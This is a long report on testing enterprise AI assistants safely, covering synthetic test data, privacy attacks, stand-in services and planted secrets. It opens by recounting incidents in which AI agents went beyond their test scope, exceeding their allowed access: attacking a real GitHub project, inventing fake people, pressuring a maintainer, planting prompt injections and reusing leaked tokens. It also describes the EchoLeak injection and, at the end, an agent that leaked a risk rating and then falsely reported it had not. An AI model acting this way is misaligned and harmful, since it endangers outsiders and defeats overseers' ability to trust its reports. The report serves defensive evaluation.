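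AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

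In the most serious case, the Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub. It created fake people to vouch for the code and pressured the project's maintainer. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted prompt injections for other people's coding agents. One agent left public notes and accounts for others working on the same challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public.

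AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it concedes that harm was sometimes avoided only narrowly and because people were careful. A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access, according to material from AISI's technical paper that Willison reproduces.

AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began. The team's general monitoring had flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour. Monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran might have caught the agent sooner, but AISI had none.

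AISI had put no barrier between the agents and the internet, so the failure was in its judgement of risk. It had considered open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but it did not explain what they could do on the internet. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. A list of approved download sites would have blocked some of the behaviour here, but GitHub would probably have been on the list.

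The open connection also let AISI find out that a model would do this. In a sealed range, the agent could not have created fake accounts or contacted a maintainer, and the transcripts might have shown little more than a few refused connections. But the people the agent targeted had not agreed to take part in a test.

### Which failures were escapes

Of the three main cases, only OpenAI's was an escape, although news reports often describe all these incidents as escapes. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to get through a barrier that the company had built and tested. Claude used a connection that was open by mistake, though Good Morning America reported that Anthropic's models "had escaped". AISI's agents used a connection that was open on purpose, and AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* correctly noted in August that they had not escaped an isolated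 environment.

The difference matters to a reviewer because each cause needs a different remedy. Testers can't patch a flaw that hasn't been found, so they have to assume that some service will fail and limit what an agent would gain from it. They could give each run its own package service, or use one that holds a fixed set of software and has no internet connection of its own. A misconfiguration is much easier to deal with because testers can look for it before the test starts. Deliberate access needs no repair, but somebody has to decide again, for each more capable model, whether the realism is worth the risk to outsiders.

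The cause of a breach is a poor guide to how much damage it did. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* reports that Irregular told Reuters the Meta case did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That may well be true, but an organisation was still broken into. In the Anthropic incidents, weak passwords and other basic lapses were enough for Claude to get in.

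Frontier Security, a US research firm, found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had gone to GitHub for the answers to a security test. Frontier described this as bypassing a sandbox, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* described it similarly. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier had not intentionally enabled internet access, and the maker of the testing tool replied that users are responsible for configuring it. This looks more like a misconfiguration than an escape through an unknown flaw. Kimi K3 did not attack any outside target. Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

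### Unsolvable tasks and disabled safeguards

Many of these agents turned to outside systems after failing to solve the task as set. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that one of the models had solved.

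ExploitGym says that some of its tasks may be impossible to solve, but OpenAI's figures do not show how many of the unsolved tasks are impossible. The figures also do not separate the effect of difficulty from that of time. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and hard tasks tend to need more reasoning. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the correct answer. They had read online that the grader would also check how they found it, but OpenAI's version did not check this.

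AISI's evidence is mixed too. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed and still took unsanctioned action, so impossible tasks cannot fully explain the behavior.

Still, this matters for much more ordinary tests. The OpenAI agent that attacked the package service on 8 May was working on a spreadsheet and could not open the linked files. An office assistant will often come across broken links and missing permissions, and far more of them in a sandbox with no network. So besides hiding some failures, cutting the connection may provoke behaviour the assistant would not otherwise show. OpenAI's agent was still in training, so a finished product may well behave better. The firm's team can check by including a few impossible tasks and watching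 whether the assistant reports the problem or looks for a way round it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had also tested the models without some of the safeguards that customers normally get. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, since a determined attacker may get past a filter. But without the filter, the test environment has to stop anything the filter would have stopped.

The lack of safeguards may have made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a later model, would have blocked the three incidents it had first disclosed. The companies that make the safeguards ran these tests after the fact, and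 OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary.

If the results hold up, a firm should not assume that a commercial assistant will behave like the models in these incidents. It also should not assume that the underlying model is safe on its own, because some of the protection comes from the instructions and software around it. A firm that builds its own assistant on the same model may not get those safeguards. The team should test the assistant in the configuration employees will use, and ask the vendor which protections would be lost if that configuration changed.

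## Synthetic data and the failures it leaves out

Testing the assistant, even in its normal configuration, requires mail for it to read. Synthetic mail avoids exposing real messages directly, but several common methods generate it from real records, and traces of those records can survive. Other methods use no real records, but the resulting mailbox may resemble the firm's so little that it leaves out the firm's worst weaknesses.

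### Four ways to make test data

Masking, which changes or removes the parts of real records that identify people, stays closest to the original. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, rebuilt a masking procedure that NHS England had described. The procedure merges detailed categories into broader ones, blurs dates and places, deletes rows with rare values and caps extreme numbers. It also ensures that at least k people share each combination of certain personal details, with k set to 10 in one test. The result is a coarser copy of the real rows, so someone who knows enough about a person may still recognise that person's row. Mail is harder to mask than a table because an identifying detail can appear anywhere in a sentence. For example, neighbours would know who "the tenant whose ceiling fell in last March" is without seeing a name.

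A programmer can instead generate the data from rules, using lists of invented names, a format for invoice numbers and a schedule for how many messages arrive each day. The output is tidy and repetitive. Because no real records are used, it can leak only what the programmer copied into the rules. For example, if the programmer sets the salary range using the lowest and highest figures on the real payroll, the test data may reveal what the chief executive earns.

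For more realistic data, the firm can fit a statistical or generative model to its real records and sample new ones from it. The simplest models count how often each value occurs in each column and sample each column separately. More elaborate models also learn which values occur together. For mail, the firm could fine-tune a language model (train it further) on its own messages. The new records share many patterns with the old ones but do not correspond to them one by one. However, *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) points out that such models can memorise individual records and reproduce them exactly or almost exactly.

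A language model can also invent a whole organisation from a short description, including its staff, its projects and several years of mail. If the description contains nothing confidential, the output can't leak the firm's secrets. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, suggests that data generated from a record format alone may be good enough to stress-test software that loads records. Such data is less useful to a researcher who wants to know how treatments relate to outcomes, because those relationships exist only in the real data.

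A model may also produce a real person's details by accident. Amin and colleagues trained a model on about half of a set of finance records and compared its output with both halves. They found 763 matches with personal details, and 271 of those came from the half the model had not trained on. They call such matches phantom disclosures.

An invented client is a practical hazard for an assistant that can send mail, even when no real person's data has leaked. The client's address may belong to a stranger, much as the fictional company in Irregular's exercise shared its name with a real domain. The team should put every invented address on a domain the firm controls.

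### Working out who was in the source data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to work out whether it was in the source data. Learning this can be harmful by itself. For example, if a firm builds test data from the files of employees under investigation, anyone who learns that a colleague's file was in the source also learns that the colleague is under investigation. Researchers also use membership inference as a general measure of privacy. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) explains that protection against it implies protection against worse attacks, such as reconstructing a whole record.

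Stadler and colleagues published an early and influential result at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. Their attacker starts with data similar to the source and trains a generator on it many times, with and without the target's record. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart and applies it to the published synthetic data.

The researchers tried this on randomly chosen records and on deliberately unusual ones. The random records had almost complete protection, but most of the unusual ones had much less. With one generator, an unusual record from a Texas hospital dataset had practically none, so the attacker did about as well with the synthetic data as with the real data. Masking also protected the unusual records unevenly. It protected those it was likely to delete, but left three of the five exposed to at least one attack.

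Newer generators have not removed the problem. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 71 participants attacked synthetic versions of a Czech bank's transactions, trying to tell which real transactions had been in the source data. Using only the synthetic data, the winning team identified 25% of the source records while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. At that error rate, guessing would have identified 10%. Half of the candidate records were in the source, so about 71% of the records the team flagged were correct. That is far from certainty, but it shows that data many firms would treat as anonymous can leak information about its source.

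The winners' success rate rose to 46% when they had access to the generator. A firm that fits a generator to real records should therefore protect the generator as carefully as the records, or delete it once the test data is ready. If a vendor runs the generator, the firm should ask who else can use it.

An organisation's records usually come in linked tables, such as tables of employees, their messages and the files they share. The contest's winners did slightly worse on linked tables, at 23% without the generator and 35% with it. The lower scores may be due more to the attacks than to the data, because *Finding Connections* (2026) concludes that current techniques do not successfully exploit the links between tables.

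Synthetic text also leaks information about its source data. Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on film reviews and, separately, on news articles, and then generated new text. Using only that text, they tried to tell which records had been in the source data. They scored their attack by how often it would rank a source record above one from outside the source, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. The attack scored 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news.

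A firm can ask a model to rewrite its real mail without the personal details, but the result can still leak them. Amin and colleagues tested this by telling a Gemini model to avoid exact sentences and leave out personal information. In one of their six datasets, they found 121 matches with rare personal details, 116 from records the model had rewritten and five from a comparison group of about the same size. Some other datasets showed no significant leak of this kind. Rewriting also keeps the meaning of a message, which can identify its writer even after every name is removed. An attack based on similarity of meaning scored 0.93 for comments on New York Times articles.

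To show that synthetic data is safe, vendors often measure how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real one. A dataset passes if it is no closer to the source than other real records are. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, half of the leading vendors rely entirely on such tests. For *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, most of which passed. Membership inference worked just as well on the datasets that passed as on those that failed, and for some unusual records it scored above 0.8. The tests catch a generator that mostly copies its source, but a pass is very weak evidence that nothing else leaks.

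This also matters legally, because regulators in the EU and the UK ask whether a competent and motivated intruder could single a person out, link records about them or infer facts about them. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that synthetic data without extra protection does not meet this standard. The attacks described above also make it hard to accept the claim by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that re-identification is "virtually impossible".

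The UK's Information Commissioner's Office recognises in its guidance *Synthetic data* that membership inference works against some methods. It suggests removing outliers or using differential privacy, but warns that this may make the data less useful. The firm would be wise to treat any mail generated from its real mail as personal data.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a calculation, such as the training of a generator. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised algorithm A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

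P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here P is a probability, e is about 2.718 and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for the privacy guarantee to fail. A smaller ε (epsilon) makes the guarantee stronger but usually requires more random noise, which makes the synthetic data less accurate.

Suppose the firm generates synthetic mail from its real mail, and an outsider wants to know whether a certain client's messages were in the source. If they were left out, the synthetic mail would have a 10% chance of including a complaint about a flooded warehouse. Under differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0, including the client's messages can raise that chance to at most 27.2%, which is 10% multiplied by 2.718. Finding such a complaint would give the outsider some evidence that the messages were in the source, but the complaint could easily be there by coincidence.

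The same rule limits how confident the outsider can become that the client was in the original data. If they gave this a probability of p beforehand, seeing the synthetic data can raise it to at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε), an expression Amin and colleagues use in their tests.

| Epsilon | Highest confidence, starting from 1% | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
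| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

At an epsilon of 10, the formula rules out almost nothing. Yet when Amin and colleagues trained a generator at that setting, their own tests found no significant leak. In the finance records, 15 of its 26 matches with personal details came from the source and 11 from the comparison group, a split consistent with chance. They also ran an attack designed by Meeus and colleagues, which looks for traces of specially written records added to the source. It found a small but significant leak in one of the three datasets, scoring 0.56 where guessing scores 0.5. Differentially private training may protect people much better in practice than a large epsilon guarantees. But these results cover only the attacks the researchers tried, whereas a small epsilon also limits attacks nobody has invented yet.

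A reviewer should also ask what counts as one person's data. Two guarantees with the same epsilon are not directly comparable if they protect different units, as Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that NIST has since replaced with a final version. Suppose the firm's software protects each email at an epsilon of 1, and a client appears in 20 emails. The guarantee for the client as a whole then has an epsilon of 20, which is practically worthless.

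Software errors can also undermine the privacy guarantee. Stadler and colleagues tested two differentially private generators at an epsilon of 0.1, which should have limited the attacker's advantage to about 0.11 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). For two of the five unusual hospital records, it was above 0.9. Both programs had read the range of each number and the list of categories directly from the real data, outside the protected calculation, so one extreme value could expose a person, as in the payroll rule above. After the researchers repaired the programs, most of the unusual records had the guaranteed protection.

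Near and Darais say that this kind of programming, like cryptography, is easy to get wrong, and they advise using existing libraries where possible. They also warn that a breach of the raw data cancels the guarantee. If the team copies 2,000 mailboxes to a new server to train a generator, that server could become a bigger risk than the synthetic mail.

When NIST released the final guidelines in March 2025, Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said there was "no simple answer" for balancing privacy with usefulness. He added that small groups stand out, so they may need more noise. That tradeoff is awkward for a security test because the noise hides the unusual cases that are most likely to cause trouble.

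### What invented data hides

An invented firm starts out without the access mistakes found in real ones. A language model that invents a personnel folder will probably give access only to the personnel department. In a real firm, somebody may have shared that folder with all 2,000 employees years ago and then forgotten about it. Hardly anyone noticed, because they would have had to know where to look. An assistant that searches everything its user can open may find the folder when an employee asks an innocent question about pay.

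Labels in synthetic data are also too accurate. Many firms label documents as public, internal or confidential, and write rules that depend on the label. If a program generates each document together with its label, the two will nearly always match. Real employees reuse a public template, type a client's medical details into it and leave the old label in place. A test on generated documents can show whether the assistant obeys labels, but not how much confidential text the firm has mislabelled.

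Real mail also contains working passwords, because people send them to colleagues and forget to delete them. Invented mail contains none unless the testers add planted secrets, which are fake credentials or records whose leak they can trace. Testers will tend to put these where they already suspect an agent will look. An agent may look elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did when they found 14 working logins in a public dataset.

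Privacy protection affects unusual records most, such as a thread with 400 replies, two employees with the same name, or a contract that is half in Polish. Masking tends to delete them, and the regulator's advice to remove outliers has the same effect. Generated text also tends to be ordinary. Meeus and colleagues found that a model can memorise a very strange passage yet be unlikely to repeat it when generating normal-looking text. That helps privacy, but it means a mailbox sampled from such a model will probably contain fewer surprises than the real one.

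Testers also have to add hostile messages themselves, because a model that generates an office's mail will mostly write what honest colleagues and clients send. They can add only attacks they know about or can think of, so the tests can miss other attacks that strangers send to the firm's real mailboxes.

### Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Two documented failures offer a check on these arguments. Aim Labs researchers reported EchoLeak, the crafted-email flaw, to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft finished a fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) quotes the advisory in which Microsoft confirmed the flaw.

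Willison (2025) attributes this type of attack to a combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and some way to send the data out. A synthetic mailbox can supply all three. A few invented client records would have been enough for the private data, because the flaw did not depend on what the stolen text said.

An ordinary synthetic mailbox would have missed EchoLeak because it would have contained no suitable attack. Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack combined several tricks to get past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter and its removal of links, so the test needed a skilled attacker. A team that sent only simple hostile emails would have seen the filter stop them and might have concluded that the assistant was safe. To detect the leak, the team would also have needed a live network connection, or at least a record of attempted connections. Real mail would hardly have improved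 the chances of finding the flaw, since there is no evidence that anyone used it maliciously.

The other failure involved confidentiality labels. Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat was processing labelled emails incorrectly, in a notice quoted by Willing (2026) in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*. The assistant summarised confidential messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where customers had set rules to prevent it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected. According to TechInformed, customers first reported the behaviour on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February.

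Accounts differ on how serious this was. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes privacy breaches. Microsoft said nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). That is plausible, since people can normally read their own sent mail and drafts. But customers had set rules to keep confidential text away from the assistant, whoever was asking, and those rules failed.

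A synthetic mailbox could easily have revealed this bug. The team would have needed one labelled message in each folder, a working rule and a request for a summary. The contents of the messages would not have mattered. A team would have missed the bug if it had generated only incoming mail, the obvious choice for a mail assistant, or had left out the labels because the contents were fake anyway.

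The reports date the discovery of the bug but do not establish when Microsoft introduced it. If it arrived with an update in January, a careful test the previous autumn would not have found it. The firm should therefore keep its synthetic mailbox and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the product.

In both cases, a good synthetic mailbox could have revealed the failure without any real mail. But these two failures are probably not typical. They came from Microsoft's product and affected many customers, so researchers and journalists had reason to write about them. A folder that one firm shared by mistake in 2019 is unlikely to be reported, and no other firm could find it by testing.

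### Copying permissions without contents

A firm could combine real and synthetic data by copying its real permission structure and inventing only the contents. The team would export the list of accounts and groups, the folders, the access rules, the labels, and the size and date of every file. It would replace the names, then fill each file with invented text. The folder from 2019 would still be open to everyone, and the assistant would work at the same scale as in real use.

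| Failure | Wholly invented firm | Real permissions, invented contents |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | Missing, unless testers add them | Present, but it is hard to tell which ones matter |
| Mislabelled documents | Missing, unless testers add them | Missing, because the real text has gone |
| Forgotten credentials | Missing, unless testers plant fake ones | The same, though a search of the real files can show where to plant them |
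| Unusual records | Mostly missing | Odd sizes, dates and folder layouts survive, but odd wording does not |
| Hostile messages | Only those that testers write | Only those that testers write |

The copy is a clear improvement, but it doesn't fully restore any of the five. It is strongest on permissions, but even there it is incomplete. Suppose 12,000 of the firm's files are open to all staff. Nearly all of them should be, such as the holiday policy and the canteen menu, but 40 are open by mistake, and three of those list salaries. The copy reproduces all 12,000 permissions correctly, but because the contents are invented, nothing in it shows which three files list salaries.

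The assistant's search makes this worse because it looks for text that seems relevant to the request instead of reading every file the user can open. A real salary list might come up when someone asks about pay, because it contains the word "salary" next to people's names. If the same file in the copy contains invented text about office furniture, the assistant will probably never open it. The test would then record no leak, even though the permission that allows the leak is also in the copy.

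The team could reduce this problem by giving each file invented text on the same subject as the original. However, a program would have to read the real files to find out their subjects, which brings back some of the risk the team was trying to avoid. Summaries such as "salary list, legal department" are much less sensitive than the lists themselves, but an outsider could still learn a lot about the firm from a few thousand of them.

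The folder and permission structure is sensitive even without the files' contents. A folder called "Redundancies, spring" reveals a plan, and the membership of a group with access to one investigation reveals who is running it. Replacing the names helps, but perhaps not enough. Stadler and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers linked supposedly anonymous social-network data back to real people, and a map of who shares files with whom has a similar structure. An attacker could also use the copy to identify which accounts are worth stealing. Differential privacy is not an easy solution, because the noise it adds may hide details such as a single misplaced permission.

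The firm can learn some of what the copy reveals with less work. An administrator can list every file open to all 2,000 employees without running the assistant, and ordinary search software can then check those files for salaries, passwords and client details without copying them. The firm can start fixing what this finds at once, and closing the 2019 folder is worth doing whether or not the firm buys the assistant.

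The copied structure is still useful for testing how the assistant works with the permissions. The team can sign in as a junior employee, ask for a file that only directors may open, and see whether the assistant refuses. It can then remove someone from a group and check whether the assistant stops using that group's files immediately or keeps answering from an old index. These tests need realistic groups and folders, but the text in the files can be nonsense as long as the assistant can find it.

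A firm of this size could sensibly build a wholly invented mailbox for the hostile emails, with labelled messages in every folder. The team could also copy the permission structure of one or two departments with complicated access rules, and guard the copy as confidential data. It should search the live files separately for passwords and wrongly shared documents. Mislabelled documents and odd records that no search rule describes would remain largely untested, and the firm would probably encounter them only in a limited trial on real data.

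## Fake services and planted secrets

An invented mailbox gives the assistant something to leak, but the test also needs a destination. The team cannot let the leak reach a real outsider, and a closed network may stop the assistant before it does anything informative. A stand-in service avoids both problems by simulating an outside system, such as a mail server. It accepts what the assistant sends, returns a plausible reply and records everything.

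The hostile email described earlier tells the assistant to open a link with a client's bank details in the address. If a firewall refuses the connection, its log may show only which site the assistant tried to reach, because the rest of the address is sent after the connection opens. A reviewer could not tell from that log whether the assistant was attempting theft or loading a harmless link preview. A stand-in web server would receive the whole address, including the bank details, and return an ordinary-looking page, so the team could watch what the assistant does next.

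Blocking loses less information if it happens closer to the agent. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) put a gateway between agents and simulated versions of ten business systems, such as Slack and Salesforce. The gateway blocked every change an agent tried to make but kept the full text of the request. An attempt to send a customer a confidential score counted as a disclosure even though nothing arrived. In a few tasks the gateway reported that the change had succeeded, but in most it reported failure, so those tests could not show what the agent would have done after succeeding.

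### What malware researchers learned

Malware analysts faced this problem long before AI agents existed. They have to run a program to find out what it does. A spam program usually needs instructions from its owner's server, so it will probably do nothing in full isolation, but with an open connection it will send spam to strangers. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe a system they had used for six years to run such programs without harming anyone.

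GQ decides for each connection whether to let it through, slow it down, drop it, send it to a different machine, change its contents, or divert it to a "sink", a simple stand-in that accepts any traffic. Setting the rules for a new program takes much slow manual work. The analysts first divert everything to the sink, study what the program tried to send, work out which traffic is a request for instructions, and let only that through. They then run the program again and adjust the rules until it works normally while its spam and attacks stay inside.

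The sink sometimes caught behaviour that nobody expected. In 2008 the analysts were studying Storm, a network of hijacked computers, when file-transfer connections began arriving at the sink. Somebody was trying to use the hijacked machines to insert malicious code into other people's web pages. Articles at the time often described this type of Storm machine as a harmless message relay, so analysts who believed them might have let the attacks through.

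A stand-in also had to be convincing in ways that were hard to predict. Spam programs from the Waledac family stopped working because the sink did not greet them as Google's mail server would. The analysts let one harmless test message go to Google, and their machines ended up on a blacklist because Google recognised an odd word that the program used to introduce itself. They then changed the sink so that it fetched the real server's greeting and repeated it. At other times the sink followed the official mail standard too strictly. Spam programs that deviated from the standard connected many times without ever sending a message, so the analysts collected hardly any spam even though the number of connections looked healthy.

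Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012) also saw spam programs stop when a local server accepted all their mail. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, their paper, reviewed 36 papers whose experiments relied on running malware. Containment was relevant to 28 of these, and 71% of the 28 did not mention it. They advise researchers to consider giving malware internet access, but to divert its spam and its attempts to infect other machines.

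Internet access makes such experiments harder to repeat. *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* (Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti) points out that the result depends on outside servers that the analyst does not control. A team that uses only fake services can reset them before each run. An office assistant is easier to test than malware in one respect, because nobody designed it to hide from analysts. The model may still notice that a service is fake and behave differently, however.

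### Real software, coded copies and language models

A team can build a stand-in by running the real software privately with invented data, by writing code that imitates it, or by having a language model make up its responses. ToolEmu, a test system from 2023, took the last approach. One model imitated the tools that an agent called, and another judged whether the agent's actions were risky. This is quick because the tester only has to describe a tool, not build it. But the model may invent a response that the real tool would never give, and the agent may then fail in a situation that could not occur. Human reviewers therefore checked whether ToolEmu's failures were realistic, and found that most, but not all, were.

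Several later tests use real or coded services instead. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two working Salesforce accounts with synthetic customer records, 29,101 in one and 54,569 in the other. They asked people who use such systems at work to try the accounts. About two-thirds rated the business-to-business version as realistic or highly realistic, and 62.3% said the same of the consumer version.

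Coded copies of real services are rarely complete. Sadon and colleagues used a simulator of Amazon's cloud that covers 23 services and supports 868 of the 2,403 operations Amazon publishes for them. An agent that tries one of the other operations will get an error it would not get from Amazon, which may lead it to try a different approach.

Language models are still useful for playing the people an agent talks to, because a fixed script cannot answer every question the agent might ask. Huang and colleagues checked 20 conversations with their simulated user and found that it misunderstood the request and gave an irrelevant reply in one of them.

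The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested how much the environment affects evaluation results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that each institute built its own version of the same 12 office and personal tasks and tested the same three models. The share of runs in which a model did everything correctly sometimes differed a lot between the two versions. On the tasks that Singapore designed, one model managed this in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's version and 35.0% in Korea's. However, the share of runs with no data-handling failure differed by less than eight percentage points for each model and set of tasks. With only three models, this is limited evidence, but it suggests that a reasonable stand-in for the real environment can give useful results about leaks even if it is a poor guide to how well the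 tool does its job.

### Making each secret traceable

A stand-in's log is only useful if the team can recognise confidential data in it. The simplest way is to plant a secret in each sensitive document and search the log for it. The secret has to be a string that would not appear by chance, or the search will report false leaks. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, an automatic check for leaked answers searched for marker strings and reported 348 hits across seven tasks. People read every hit and found no real leak. One of the markers was the phrase "ground truth", which agents also used for test cases they had made up themselves.

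Sadon and colleagues used unique strings for another purpose, to tell whether a model had read a misleading record they had planted. The same method works for secrets. A team that records both what the assistant reads and what it sends can distinguish documents the assistant read and kept private from documents it never opened. Only the former provide evidence of good behaviour.

If the team also generates new secrets for every session, each secret identifies both a document and a session. The team can tell which route the secret took by checking which fake service received it.

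### An illustrative trial

The numbers in this example are invented. The firm's team plants a secret in each of 40 documents and runs 200 sessions with the assistant. A script replaces all 40 secrets before each session, so the trial uses 8,000 different strings. Half of the sessions include a hostile email. The team searches for the strings, including versions in common encodings, in everything the fake services receive, and finds that the assistant sent out one string in each of three sessions.

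| Session | Document | Route | What a closed network would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Old email with a client's bank details | Web address that a hostile email told the assistant to open | Refused connection to an unfamiliar site |
| 118 | Shared file with a building's alarm code | Web address from the same hostile email | Refused connection to the same site |
| 164 | Contract summary with a client's reference number | Second email to a supplier, with no attack involved | Failure to send the first email |

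The reviewer finds two separate faults. In sessions 31 and 118, the assistant opened a link from a stranger without asking anyone, so the firm could require approval before it opens such links. In session 164, an employee asked the assistant to order some parts, and the supplier, played by a language model, asked what they were for. The assistant pasted part of a client's contract into its reply. Requiring approval for links would not have prevented this, but the firm could limit which files the assistant may use when it writes to outsiders.

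The record of what the assistant read is just as important. If it opened only 26 of the 40 documents, the trial did not test whether it would leak the other 14, so the team needs to write requests that would lead the assistant to them.

If the network had been closed, the team would have seen two refused connections and an email that failed to send. The firewall log would not have shown that the connections were about to carry bank details and an alarm code. The supplier would never have received the first email or asked the question that led to the leak in session 164. The team could have truthfully reported that no data left the sandbox in 200 sessions, and the reviewer might have approved the assistant with both faults still in it.

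Three leaks in 200 test sessions do not mean that 1.5% of real sessions would leak, because the team chose how many test sessions had hostile emails, and employees will make requests the team did not think of.

### How agents handle data in invented workplaces

Leaks without an attacker, as in session 164, are common in tests that use invented workplaces. Of CRMArena-Pro's 4,280 requests, 3,800 test ordinary work in sales and customer service. The other 480 ask for something the agent should refuse to reveal, such as another customer's order, an internal sales figure or an unpublished pricing rule. Without special instructions, each of the nine models refused fewer than 3% of these. An explicit instruction to protect confidential information helped, but not enough. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals from 0.4% to 24.2% when the model had to answer in a single turn, while its success on two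 types of customer-facing task fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents reveal private details that nobody asked for. It used private copies of a discussion forum, a shopping site and GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Each of its 246 tasks comes with a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that contains the information the agent needs along with private information it doesn't need. In one task, the agent had to approve a code change based on a chat that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence, and it included the absence in its comment.

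Agents built on three GPT-4 models kept the private details out in 54% to 75% of tasks, and the other agents did so in 88% to 90%. Privacy instructions with worked examples raised the overall range to 82% to 94%, but slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. Most of the leaks were in long free text. At least one agent leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list, which suggests that an assistant whose main job is to draft replies may be especially prone to leaks.

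GPT-4o refused none of the confidential requests in the same one-answer setting of CRMArena-Pro, but it protected the private details in 64% of AgentDAM tasks. These results are compatible because CRMArena-Pro tests whether an agent refuses a direct request for confidential information, while AgentDAM only requires the agent to leave private details out. A reviewer who sees a single "privacy score" should ask which of these it measures.

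Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models whether sharing each private detail would be acceptable, and concluded that the answers make models look more careful than they are. This holds for the GPT-4 models. GPT-4o-mini, for example, answered correctly in 89% of cases but protected the data in only 54% of tasks. However, the paper's comparison appears to use task completion figures instead of privacy scores. When the privacy scores are used, the two Llama models protected data more often than their answers suggested. With either set of figures, asking an assistant how it would behave is a poor substitute for observing its behavior.

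The problem persists in newer models. In October 2026, Sadon and colleagues ran 19 models on 41 tasks, three times each. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 249 sent sensitive data to the wrong audience, and all but one of the models did this at least once. Twelve models told a customer the company's confidential estimate of how likely that customer was to leave. Better instructions may not be enough to prevent such leaks. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that agents that lack information they need turn to sources they are not authorised to use, and that a manipulated website can then get them to disclose what they found. Telling the agents to use only the information they needed reduced these leaks but did not eliminate them, and the agents completed fewer tasks.

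An agent can also avoid leaks by doing very little. Amazon's Nova Pro was among the four models with the fewest violations in the October test, but it did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety check as "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step where it could have leaked something. On one set of tasks, 19.1% of one model's checks were marked this way. The firm's team should also report the share of "not applicable" checks, because otherwise an assistant that keeps giving up will look safe.

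An agent's own account of what it did is not reliable evidence. In one of the institutes' runs, an agent handling a refund noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating, but revealed it to the customer anyway. It then reported that it had not revealed the rating, and only the record of the message showed the leak.

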